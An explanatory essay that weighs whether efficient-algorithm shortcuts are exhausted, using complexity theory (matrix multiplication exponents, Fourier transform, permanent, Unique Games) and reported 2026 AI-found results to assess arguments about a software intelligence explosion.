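# Are the Shortcuts to Efficient Algorithms Exhausted? The Limits of Computer Science and the Growth of Machine Intelligence

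## What a shortcut is, and what the argument claims

Many computing problems seem to require an enormous amount of work until someone finds a regularity that lets a program solve them with much less. Mathematicians were finding such shortcuts long before computers existed. AI systems now look for them too, and in 2026 they found some that most specialists had not expected to exist. People disagree about how many valuable shortcuts remain. The answer matters for artificial intelligence because an AI system is itself a program. If programs of its kind could run with far less computation, existing machines could support far more capable systems. The *exhaustion claim* is that people have already found the shortcuts with large effects.

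### Algorithms and their running time

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that turns an input into an answer. Long division is one example. An algorithm's *running time* is the number of basic steps it takes, written as a function of the size of the input, n. For example, looking for a name in an unsorted list of n names takes up to n steps.

The growth rate of the running time matters most. Running time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if each item added to the input multiplies the work, as with 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that performs a billion steps a second finishes the n² job in a hundred-thousandth of a second and the 2ⁿ job in about 40 trillion years. In those 40 trillion years, a machine twice as fast could finish the exponential job for only 101 items.

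An *upper bound* is a number of steps that some known algorithm achieves. The problem 3SUM asks whether any three of n given integers add up to zero. Trying every triple takes about n³/6 steps, but a cleverer algorithm needs only about n², as the computer scientist Bill Gasarch notes in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Lance Fortnow. So n² is an upper bound for 3SUM. A *lower bound* is a number of steps that no algorithm of a stated kind can go below. Finding the largest of n numbers by comparing them in pairs takes at least n − 1 comparisons, because every number except the largest has to turn out smaller at least once. Going through the list and keeping the largest so far takes exactly n − 1, so the two bounds are equal and no method based on such comparisons can do better.

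They seldom meet so easily. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, takes about n³ steps. Decades of improvements had lowered the exponent from 3 to just over 2.371 by August 2026, when Google DeepMind set a new record, and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts that Gasarch had thought 2.25 might be the best possible but had never considered that someone might prove it. In November OpenAI proved it for algorithms that take the form of arithmetic circuits.

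Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by running time. P contains the problems, such as 3SUM, that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is easy for a computer. But three billion users form more than 10²²⁰⁰ groups of 300, and nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying them all.

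Some problems in NP are *NP-complete*: every problem in NP can be translated into them, so a polynomial algorithm for one would give a polynomial algorithm for all. The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, each with three alternatives, such as "a or b or not c" and "not a or c or d". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Making a and c true satisfies these two, but with thousands of interlocking conditions the search can be very hard. Tens of thousands of other problems are also NP-complete. No one knows whether any of them has a polynomial algorithm; this is the P versus NP question. Fortnow and most of the field think none does, which would mean that P ≠ NP. This is a *hardness hypothesis*, an unproved assumption that some problem has no fast algorithm, which researchers use to show that other problems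 are hard.

### Shortcuts and other ways to go faster

A *structural shortcut* is an algorithm that uses a regularity in the problem to gain a speed advantage that grows with the size of the input. Euclid described one of the oldest around 300 BC. It finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers (the largest number that divides both without a remainder).

The obvious way to find the greatest common divisor of 391 and 299 is trial division, which tests 299, 298, 297 and so on until a number divides both. It reaches the answer, 23, on the 277th test. Euclid's method instead divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder, 92. Any number that divides both 391 and 299 also divides 92, and any number that divides both 299 and 92 also divides 391, so the pair (299, 92) has the same greatest common divisor as the original pair. Dividing 299 by 92 leaves 23, which divides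 92 exactly, so Euclid's method finds the answer in three divisions.

For two numbers of 100 digits each, trial division may have to test up to 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. At a billion billion tests a second, that would take 10⁸² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Divisors come in pairs (if d divides a, so does a/d), so the search can stop at the square root, 10⁵⁰, if it checks both members of each pair. That would still take 10³² seconds, or about three trillion trillion years.

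With Euclid's method, every two divisions reduce the larger number to less than half its size. If the smaller number is at most half the larger, the remainder is smaller still; if it is more than half, it goes into the larger number once and leaves less than half. Since 10¹⁰⁰ is about 2³³², the process must end within about 665 divisions. In 1844 Gabriel Lamé proved a tighter limit of five times the number of digits in the smaller number, which is 500 here. A typical pair needs fewer than 200. Each division takes at most about 10,000 single-digit operations, so the whole calculation takes at most five million operations, or a few thousandths of a second on a laptop. If the input size n is the number of digits, trial division needs up to 10ⁿ tests, while Euclid's method needs at most 5n divisions.

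Suppose a computer performs a billion tests a second for one day. Trial division can then handle numbers of 13 digits. Rewriting the code to run a thousand times faster raises the limit to 16 digits. This is a *constant-factor gain*, a speedup by a fixed multiple that does not grow with the size of the input. Hardware can provide the same kind of gain, but someone has to build and power it. A million such computers running the original code could handle 19 digits. Euclid's method, running on just one of those computers at a billion single-digit operations a second, can handle more than 25,000 digits in the same day.

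A heuristic, by contrast, does well on many inputs but carries no guarantee for the rest. Practical programs for 3-SAT use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, which turns each dead end in the search into a new condition that rules out similar dead ends. Such a program can still take exponential time in the worst case, but the instances that engineers need to solve usually have regularities that contrived ones lack. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow observes that tools now often solve, or come close to solving, practical instances of two NP-complete problems: satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities. A heuristic can therefore be more useful in practice than a shortcut with a proven guarantee. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis,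 a well-known hardness hypothesis about 3-SAT, will never beat CDCL in practice.

### The exhaustion argument

The exhaustion argument uses these ideas to predict the future of AI. In full it runs as follows.

1. On fixed hardware, machine intelligence grows only through better algorithms.
2. Large gains in algorithms come from structural shortcuts.
3. People have already found the important structural shortcuts.
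4. So the growth of machine intelligence through software will be small.

The parts of the argument come from different authors and are not equally strong. The essay *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden, self-feeding rise in machine intelligence) models a system's intelligence as the quality of its software multiplied by the capability of its hardware. If hardware is fixed, intelligence can grow only through better software, but this model leaves out data. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, separates four things that make a system better at prediction: accurate calculation, speed, good starting assumptions and data. Benthall finds limits to how far a system can improve the first three by itself, but no such limit for data, which it has to collect from the world. So premise 1 holds only if the amount of data is also fixed, or if "better algorithms" includes better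 ways of gathering data.

The closest thing to a source for premise 2 is a definition in Roman Yampolskiy's *Efficiency Theory* (2011), which suggests that intelligence could mean the ability to design algorithms more efficient than brute force, or trying every possibility. On that view, intelligence is almost entirely the ability to find shortcuts. But constant-factor gains also matter, because they multiply. Ten separate doublings in speed make a program 1,024 times faster without any new structure. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that the case against powerful AI from complexity theory leaves out constant factors, and also leaves out that a small advantage in intelligence may bring a disproportionate return. If that is right, the conclusion could fail even if every important structural shortcut were already known.

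The argument depends mostly on premise 3, the exhaustion claim, which people believe for two different reasons. One is that there may be little left to find. Any fixed machine has a *ceiling*, the highest efficiency that any software could reach on it, and Benthall points out that no choice of algorithm can take a system past the speed of its hardware. That is true, but the argument also needs present software to be close to the ceiling, which Benthall's point does not show.

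The other reason is that whatever remains may be too hard to find. Benthall starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formula dI/dt = O/R, in which intelligence, I, grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, O, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, R. If the system does its own research, O rises in proportion to I, and as long as R stays constant, I grows exponentially. If R also rises in proportion to I, I grows only linearly. Benthall thinks R may well rise, because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search harder for each new one, but calls this "not a decisive argument". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes a more extreme version, the "intelligence fizzle", as one of several positions in the debate. In this version, an investment of work w returns only log(w). With base-10 logarithms, a million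 units of work return 6, and reinvesting those 6 raises the return only to 6.000003, so growth stops almost immediately.

P ≠ NP supports the exhaustion claim less than one might expect. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) argues that if the complexity classes are separate, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that better ones will come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence. This goes too far, because P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem but would still allow much faster exponential algorithms. In the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-complete, trying every tour through 20 cities means examining about 10¹⁷ of them. The best known exact algorithms take roughly 2ⁿ time, which for 20 cities is about a million, times a few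 hundred for bookkeeping. This structural shortcut reduces the work by a factor of several hundred million. P ≠ NP also doesn't rule out faster algorithms for problems already in P, where a drop from n³ to n² can decide whether a calculation is feasible.

### The contrary argument

Opponents of the argument can accept its first two premises. They deny that people have already found the important shortcuts, and they hold that the missing ones would have large effects, so software alone could make machines much more intelligent. If AI systems also do the searching, each improvement might speed up the next, a process called a software intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect high returns. Human ancestors did not need ever longer periods of evolution for each substantial gain in cognitive ability. Human civilisation has also made all its discoveries without being able to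 improve the brain's basic algorithms, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own. The comparison with evolution is suggestive at best, since natural selection and a research programme search in very different ways.

The events of autumn 2026 are better evidence, at least against the idea that theory had run out of new results. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settled 372 major open problems in mathematics. The results included the new matrix multiplication algorithm. Fortnow wrote the next day, in *Open No More* (2026), that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades combined. The AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, and none of the results brought P versus NP closer to being solved. Many of the 372 problems have nothing to do with faster algorithms, so the results are only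 partial evidence that the shortcuts are not exhausted.

### Hope and evidence

Some people would like the exhaustion claim to be true because it would make a sudden rise in machine intelligence much less likely. In the scenario that Yudkowsky calls an intelligence explosion, the first system able to improve itself does so quickly because it can rewrite its own software without waiting for new chip factories. If software could not be improved much further, machine intelligence could grow only as fast as hardware, which depends on factories and power stations that take years to build and that outsiders can see under construction.

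Keith Adams, an engineer who was at Facebook's AI laboratory when it started in 2013, makes the related argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that intractable problems limit any computing system, however clever. Adams finds this depressing when it frustrates human plans, but "a quiet gift" when it frustrates a superintelligent machine's.

None of this makes the claim any more likely to be true. Fortnow is convinced that P ≠ NP but would still prefer P = NP with an efficient algorithm, which could help cure diseases without the worry that AI systems "might rise up against us". In a comment on the same post, Gasarch doubts that civilisation would safely get through the period when such an algorithm broke its codes. Evidence for exhaustion would have to be something like proofs that existing algorithms are optimal, or measurements showing that improvements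 have become small and difficult to achieve. The long failure of clever people to find better algorithms is weaker evidence than either. In notes from about 2024, Gasarch listed it among the reasons for thinking that 3-SAT and 3SUM are hard, calling it "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. Gasarch published the notes in November 2026 because later events had made them out of date.

The contrary argument is also incomplete. It is now hard to deny that some shortcuts remain, but this falls well short of showing that machine intelligence will grow rapidly, and the reasoning has three gaps.

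Even if some shortcuts remain, they may not matter, because a shortcut may save time only on inputs that no one will ever have. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its new 3-SAT algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

A shortcut can be useful without making machines more intelligent. A better way to find greatest common divisors would help cryptographers but leave a language model about as capable as before. A faster way to multiply matrices of practical size would matter more for machine intelligence, because neural networks spend most of their running time on that operation.

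Shortcuts may matter for intelligence and still take a long time to find. Mathematicians had studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years before 2002, when three computer scientists in India found a polynomial-time algorithm that tests with certainty whether a number is prime. AI systems may search much faster than that. But *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that an explosion requires them to improve themselves faster than new ideas get harder to find. It also reports the sceptics' reply that researchers must eventually test ideas in experiments that use a lot of computing power, which is limited on fixed hardware.

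## Problems where the limit has been proved

A proof that an algorithm is optimal settles the exhaustion claim for one problem. Such proofs are hard to find because they must cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. To make this manageable, researchers fix a *model of computation*, which lists the steps an algorithm may take and how much each adds to the running time. They prove a lower bound for algorithms that use only these steps. An algorithm that takes a step outside the model may still be faster.

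### Sorting by comparisons

Suppose a program has to put n different items in order, and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. The items could start in any of n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders, and each of these needs a different rearrangement. A comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can produce at most 2ᵏ sequences of results. If 2ᵏ is smaller than n!, at least two starting orders must produce the same sequence. The program will then rearrange both in the same way and get at least one wrong. So k has to be at least log₂(n!), which is roughly n log₂ n − 1.44n.

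Five items have 120 possible orders, and six comparisons can distinguish only 64 cases, so no method that sorts by comparing items can always sort five of them in six comparisons. For a million items, the same argument gives a lower bound of about 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them, never needs more than 18.95 million, so no comparison method can reduce that maximum by more than 2.5%.

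The bound applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. A program can sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100 without comparing any of them. It keeps 101 counters, goes through the marks once to count how often each occurs, and then writes out the right number of 0s, 1s, 2s and so on. This takes about two million steps.

### Matrix multiplication from 3 to 2.371

The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices combines each row of the first with each column of the second. Each of the n² entries in the result takes n multiplications, which makes n³ in all, or eight for 2-by-2 matrices.

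In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the seven products are:

p₁ = a(f − h)  
p₂ = (a + b)h  
p₃ = (c + d)e  
p₄ = d(g − e)  
p₅ = (a + d)(e + h)  
p₆ = (b − d)(g + h)  
p₇ = (a − c)(e + f)

The top row of the result is then p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆ and p₁ + p₂, and the bottom row is p₃ + p₄ and p₁ + p₅ − p₃ − p₇. For example, p₁ + p₂ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh, which is what the school method gives for the top right entry.

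Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the school method needs four, so it is hardly worth using for 2-by-2 matrices of numbers. But its formulas never swap the order of two factors, so they also work when a, b, c and the other entries are themselves matrices. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 matrix of 2-by-2 blocks. Strassen's formulas multiply two such matrices with seven block products, and each block product takes seven multiplications by the same formulas. The total is 49 multiplications instead of 64, as *After Artificial Intelligence Breaks Longstanding Matrix Multiplication Records, Humans Quickly Do Better* points out.

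Each doubling of n therefore multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. At n = 1,024, after ten doublings, Strassen's method takes 282 million multiplications and the school method takes 1.07 billion. In general, Strassen's method takes 7^(log₂ n) multiplications, or n^(log₂ 7), where log₂ 7 is just under 2.808 (Chan, 2020, *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication*). The extra additions don't change the exponent, because adding two blocks takes far less work than multiplying them.

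By the same reasoning, any recipe that multiplies v-by-v matrices with r multiplications gives an exponent of log r / log v when applied to blocks within blocks. Researchers write ω (omega) for the lowest exponent that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Since the result has n² entries, ω can't be less than 2.

Progress on matrix multiplication was fast at first and then very slow. According to Gasarch's list on Computational Complexity, Coppersmith and Winograd lowered the exponent ω to 2.376 in 1990. Five further records brought it to 2.371177 by August 2026. For n = 10,000, those 36 years of work reduced n^ω by about 4%.

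Lower bounds moved even less. The best ones showed only that the number of multiplications had to be at least a constant times n², such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², and a constant doesn't affect the exponent. In 2018 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams proved that several families of methods, including the "laser method" behind the records, could never reach exponent 2 (*Limits on Matrix Multiplication*, 2018). The proof didn't cover other methods, which might have done better.

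Many researchers expected ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, to be exactly 2. In Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Chris Umans of Caltech said, "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," and admitted that it was hard to separate scientific from wishful thinking on this question.

### How the exponent fell to 9/4

In October 2026, OpenAI used polynomial multiplication to prove that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains why polynomials help. Multiplying a polynomial with b coefficients by a single number is the same as multiplying a row of b numbers by that number, so the simplest polynomial products are also simple matrix products.

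Polynomials are also cheap to multiply. If one has a coefficients and the other b, multiplying them term by term takes ab multiplications. But the result has only a + b − 1 coefficients, so its values at a + b − 1 points determine it, and each value takes one multiplication. (The model does not charge for multiplying by fixed constants.)

OpenAI's argument showed that a fast algorithm must exist without constructing it. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructs one. Suppose a program needs the products of one polynomial A with c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on, but may carry out only c polynomial multiplications. It first forms the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the polynomials' variable, so that multiplying by z moves every coefficient up one place. It multiplies each difference by A, shifts the results by 0, 1, 2, … places and adds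 them up:

(AP₁ − zAP₂) + (zAP₂ − z²AP₃) + (z²AP₃ − z³AP₄) + …

All the terms cancel except the first and last. If c is large enough, these two occupy separate places, so the program can read off AP₁. It can then work out AP₂ from A(P₁ − zP₂), AP₃ from the next result, and so on.

This alone doesn't reduce the total work, because each difference is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials, and the extra length adds at least as much work as the missing multiplication saves. But if c is larger still, there are empty places between the two surviving terms. Following a step in OpenAI's proof, Pass takes one more polynomial and adds one of its coefficients to each difference, so that a useful part of its product with A appears in those empty places. Now c multiplications give c + 2 results. The extra coefficients carry a symbolic factor ε that keeps them from disturbing the other results,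 and a standard technique removes ε at the end.

The rest of the construction enlarges this small gain. With polynomials in two variables, the program can use the trick once in each variable and get (c + 2)² results from c² multiplications, though not all of them have the right form. For c = 4 that is 36 results from 16 multiplications, of which 26 are usable. More variables increase the gain further. Pass then combines three versions of the scheme, exchanging the roles of the inputs and the output, to reduce all the dimensions of the matrices together. The outcome is a recipe like Strassen's for blocks of some enormous fixed size, with an exponent as close as desired to

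(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

The 2 comes from the two extra results, and the 3 from the extra length of the polynomials. At c = 10 the formula gives 2.367, which already beats the record from August. At c = 100 it gives 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

Amanov and colleagues extended the bound to every field, or number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. They also proved that no other combination of the proof's ingredients would get below 9/4. Like the 2018 result, this left open whether an entirely different method could.

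### The matching lower bound

On November 24 OpenAI proved that no arithmetic circuit can multiply two n × n matrices with fewer than n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. The bound holds over every field, even if additions are not counted. An arithmetic circuit is a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions that must give the exact product for all inputs. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) sets out the theorem and its proof. OpenAI also used the proof checker Lean to formalise the statement that the exponent, ω, is 9/4, for circuits without division. Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields.

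The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin. Then one could use it to shrink certain networks of small calculations, apply it again to the smaller networks, and so on. These networks test whether all the words in a list are different, and OpenAI proved separately that a network for this test can't be smaller than a certain size. Repeated shrinking would eventually produce a network below that size, so the algorithm can't exist.

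The proof derives the number 9/4 from geometry by giving each calculation a value that behaves like a distance between points. For matrix multiplication, the critical arrangement has three points at the ends of a tripod with arms of length 1. Any two of the points are 2 apart, so the three distances add up to 6. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, gives the value of one bit shared by all three points as 8/3, and 6 divided by 8/3 is 9/4.

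Researchers have used the theorem to find limits for other problems. *Three-Block Bounds for the Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors* (2026) considers four n-by-n-by-n tables of numbers, linked like the corners of a tetrahedron. A fast way to combine them would also give a fast way to multiply matrices, so combining them must take at least about n^3.375 steps.

The table shows how the exponents affect running time for two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices. It ignores constant factors, so the times are not predictions for real machines. For the 9/4 algorithm, these factors are so large that Pass calls it "galactic".

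| Exponent | Origin | Multiplications | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | School method | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 2.807 | Strassen, 1969 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.8 minutes |
| 2.371 | Google DeepMind, August 2026 | 3.1 × 10⁹ | 3 seconds |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, October 2026 | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 2 | Impossible in this model | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |

An exponent of 2.25 reduces the work by a factor of 1,000 compared with the school method and by a factor of three compared with the record from August. An exponent of 2 would have reduced it by another factor of ten. That factor grows as the fourth root of the number of rows, so it would reach 100 for matrices with 100 million rows.

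The shortcuts for multiplying matrices were not yet exhausted in August 2026, but by the end of November they were, at least for exact arithmetic circuits and apart from savings that grow more slowly than any power of n. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that ω = 2, which would have required a shortcut that does not exist. Aaronson had doubted them, but had not expected a proof of ω > 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP.

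### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform takes N measurements of a signal, such as the air pressure in a sound recording, and calculates how strongly each of N frequencies is present. The strength of each frequency depends on all the measurements, so a direct calculation takes about N² steps. The fast Fourier transform, known since the 1960s, splits the measurements into those at even and odd positions, transforms each half, and combines the results in about N more steps. Repeating the split log₂ N times brings the total to about N log N.

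In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to just below 1. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's proof of November 24 established N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)) as both an upper and a lower bound on the number of linear gates the transform needs. Here o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as N grows. A linear gate takes two earlier values, multiplies each by a fixed constant and adds the results. The lower bound therefore covers methods that build the answer entirely from such weighted sums, as the fast Fourier transform does.

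The fast Fourier transform, from the 1960s, already achieved most of the possible reduction in steps. For about a million measurements (N = 2²⁰), the direct calculation takes 1.1 trillion steps and the fast Fourier transform takes about 21 million, which is fewer by a factor of about 50,000. The new bound is 4.7 million if one ignores constant factors and the o(1), so the 2026 algorithm saves at most another factor of four or five. A method that took only N steps would save a similar factor again, but the lower bound rules it out.

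### The permanent and VP ≠ VNP

The determinant and the permanent are two numbers calculated from a square matrix. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n matrix, both use the same n! products, each with one entry from every row and column. The permanent is the sum of these products, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of them.

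The permanent is useful for counting. Suppose the rows stand for workers and the columns for jobs, with a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job that they can do.

The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute than the permanent. The determinant of a 20-by-20 matrix is a sum of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving systems of equations, finds it in a few thousand steps. The method works because adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged. The same operation can change the permanent, and the best known way to calculate the permanent of an n-by-n matrix takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is feasible for n = 20 but not for n = 200.

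In the 1970s Leslie Valiant turned this contrast into an algebraic version of P versus NP. As Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity, VP contains the families of polynomials of moderate degree that algebraic circuits of polynomial size can compute using only addition, multiplication and constants. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. The determinant is in VP, and the permanent is among the hardest members of VNP. Proving VP ≠ VNP is therefore equivalent to proving that the permanent has no algebraic circuits of polynomial size, as *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) notes.

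Earlier proofs covered only constant-depth circuits, in which the longest chain of operations from input to output stays the same length however large the matrix is. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) records these results.

On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs without this restriction, both with Lean versions. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved the circuits must have size at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), and OpenAI proved a lower bound of exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))). The Ω means "at least some constant times". Both results hold in every field except those of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In those fields adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Both proofs end with diagonalisation, an old technique that constructs something that differs from the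 output of every small circuit.

These bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n, but only slightly faster. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms have base 2, Anthropic's bound equals n to the power (log n)^(1/3). For n = 1,000, that is about n^2.15, and it does not reach n¹⁰ until n has about 300 digits. The best known algorithm takes about 2ⁿ steps, which for n = 1,000 is a number with 302 digits. So the theorem rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, but it does not rule out one that is slightly slower than polynomial and still far faster than the best known.

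Anthropic's result also rules out calculating permanents efficiently by rewriting them as determinants of other matrices. This method works for the 2-by-2 matrix, where changing the sign of b turns the determinant into ad + bc, the permanent of the original. If the permanent of every matrix could be written as the determinant of one not much larger, Gaussian elimination could calculate it efficiently. The result implies that the second matrix must be larger than any polynomial in n.

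### The Unique Games theorem

For many problems, a nearly optimal answer is good enough, so it matters whether good approximations are also hard to find. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that they are hard to find for a large family of problems. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained a proof of the conjecture.

Suppose a long list of equations has the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b, in arithmetic modulo a fixed number p (where numbers wrap round after p − 1, like hours on a clock). If some choice of values satisfies all the equations, it is easy to find one. Choosing any value for one variable determines the variables that share an equation with it, then their neighbours, and so on. This method fails if even 1% of the equations are wrong, because every wrong equation spoils all the values that depend on it. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson 2026), Moshkovitz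 states the theorem that when 99% of the equations can be satisfied together, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) to find values that satisfy even 1% of them, provided p is large enough.

The proof, described in *What the Machine Invented* (2026), uses a polynomial-time procedure that turns any 3-SAT problem into a list of such equations. Nearly all the equations can hold at once if the 3-SAT problem has a solution, and hardly any can if it doesn't. An algorithm that told these two cases apart in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. OpenAI checked the whole argument in Lean.

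This kind of limit covers every algorithm that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, but it assumes that P ≠ NP. The bound for matrix multiplication is proved without any assumption, though only for arithmetic circuits.

The best-known consequence concerns Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Putting each point in a random group cuts half the links on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method. It places the points on a high-dimensional sphere so that linked points are far apart, and slices the sphere in two at random. If the best division of a network cuts a million links, this method cuts at least 878,000 on average.

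Until October 2026, the best hardness proof that did not rely on Khot's conjecture ruled out only guarantees above 16/17 of the best division, or about 941,000 links. *Mathematics of Data Science*, published in July 2026, explains that beating the Goemans–Williamson ratio is as hard as refuting the conjecture. Now that the conjecture is a theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 879,000 links on every such network unless P = NP. The same book notes that if the conjecture is true, semidefinite programming, the technique behind the Goemans–Williamson method, is optimal for a large class of problems. Moshkovitz adds that OpenAI also proved the limits for Max-Cut and many related problems without going through Unique Games.

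*On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) proved a related theorem in the same month. It implies that even if the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, it is NP-hard to find such a colouring with any fixed number of colours, even a million.

These theorems are the strongest support so far for the claim that the shortcuts are exhausted, because each one covers many problems. They show that either no efficient algorithm can offer better guarantees for these problems, or P = NP and far larger shortcuts exist.

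### What a lower bound leaves open

An arithmetic circuit can't inspect the digits of a number, look up results in a table or choose its next step based on what it finds, as an ordinary program can. Gasarch points out on Computational Complexity that nobody has proved the 9/4 bound for Boolean circuits, which operate on bits as computers do, although most experts would bet that it holds there too. Fortnow gives a similar warning about VP ≠ VNP, because algebraic circuits might be much weaker than Boolean ones.

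Researchers have proved little about how large Boolean circuits must be to solve specific problems. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* describes a lower bound of n times the square root of log n, where n is the input length, for a problem in E^NP. This is the first bound for that class to exceed a constant times n, even though the class is much larger than NP.

Even within its model, a bound on the exponent does little to limit constant factors. Using a method for v-by-v blocks in the standard way can multiply the work by as much as v². For the best methods of 2024, v² was larger than the number of atoms in the visible universe, according to *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024). The paper gives a way to use the same methods with a factor that grows more slowly than any power of v, which greatly reduces the work without changing the exponent.

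Many limits also disappear if an approximate answer will do. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a polynomial-time randomized method for estimating the permanent of any matrix without negative entries to within any chosen percentage. The lower bound on computing permanents exactly does not apply to it. For multiplying n × n matrices, *(Approximate) Matrix Multiplication via Convolutions* (2025) studies methods that take about rn² steps, where a larger r makes the answer more accurate. With n = 10,000 and r = 100, that is a hundredth of the work of the school method. Unusually, the Unique Games theorem limits approximate answers as well.

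Most lower bounds describe the worst case, and the inputs that people care about may be easier. In many large matrices, nearly all the entries are zero. If two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices have only 100 non-zero entries in each row, a program that skips the zeros needs at most 100 million multiplications, while the theorem's minimum for a circuit that handles every pair of matrices of that size is 500 million. Long, thin matrices are easier too. Amanov and colleagues show that the exponent for multiplying an n-by-√n matrix by a √n-by-n matrix is exactly 2, the lowest that the size of the result allows. For planar networks, which one can draw without crossing links, polynomial algorithms solve Max-Cut exactly. They also count the perfect matchings, the ways of dividing all the points into linked pairs, by choosing signs that turn the count into a determinant.

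Sometimes the hard problem can be avoided. People who multiply two n × n matrices A and B often only want to apply the result to a list of numbers x. They can multiply x by B and then by A, which takes 2n² multiplications, without computing AB. The same idea gives a fast way to check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. The check chooses the entries of x at random from a billion possible values and compares Cx with A(Bx). If C is wrong, the two agree with a probability of at most one in a billion. For n = 10,000, the check takes 300 million multiplications, fewer than the 500 million that any arithmetic circuit needs to compute the product.

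## Limits that were assumed, and the one that fell in 2026

Nobody has proved a lower bound like the one for matrix multiplication for most problems. Computer scientists still treated many of them as closed, because a fast algorithm for any of them would contradict a hardness hypothesis. Hundreds of these conditional results, perhaps thousands, relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a 1999 assumption about 3-SAT. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that disprove it.

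### The hypothesis and its strong form

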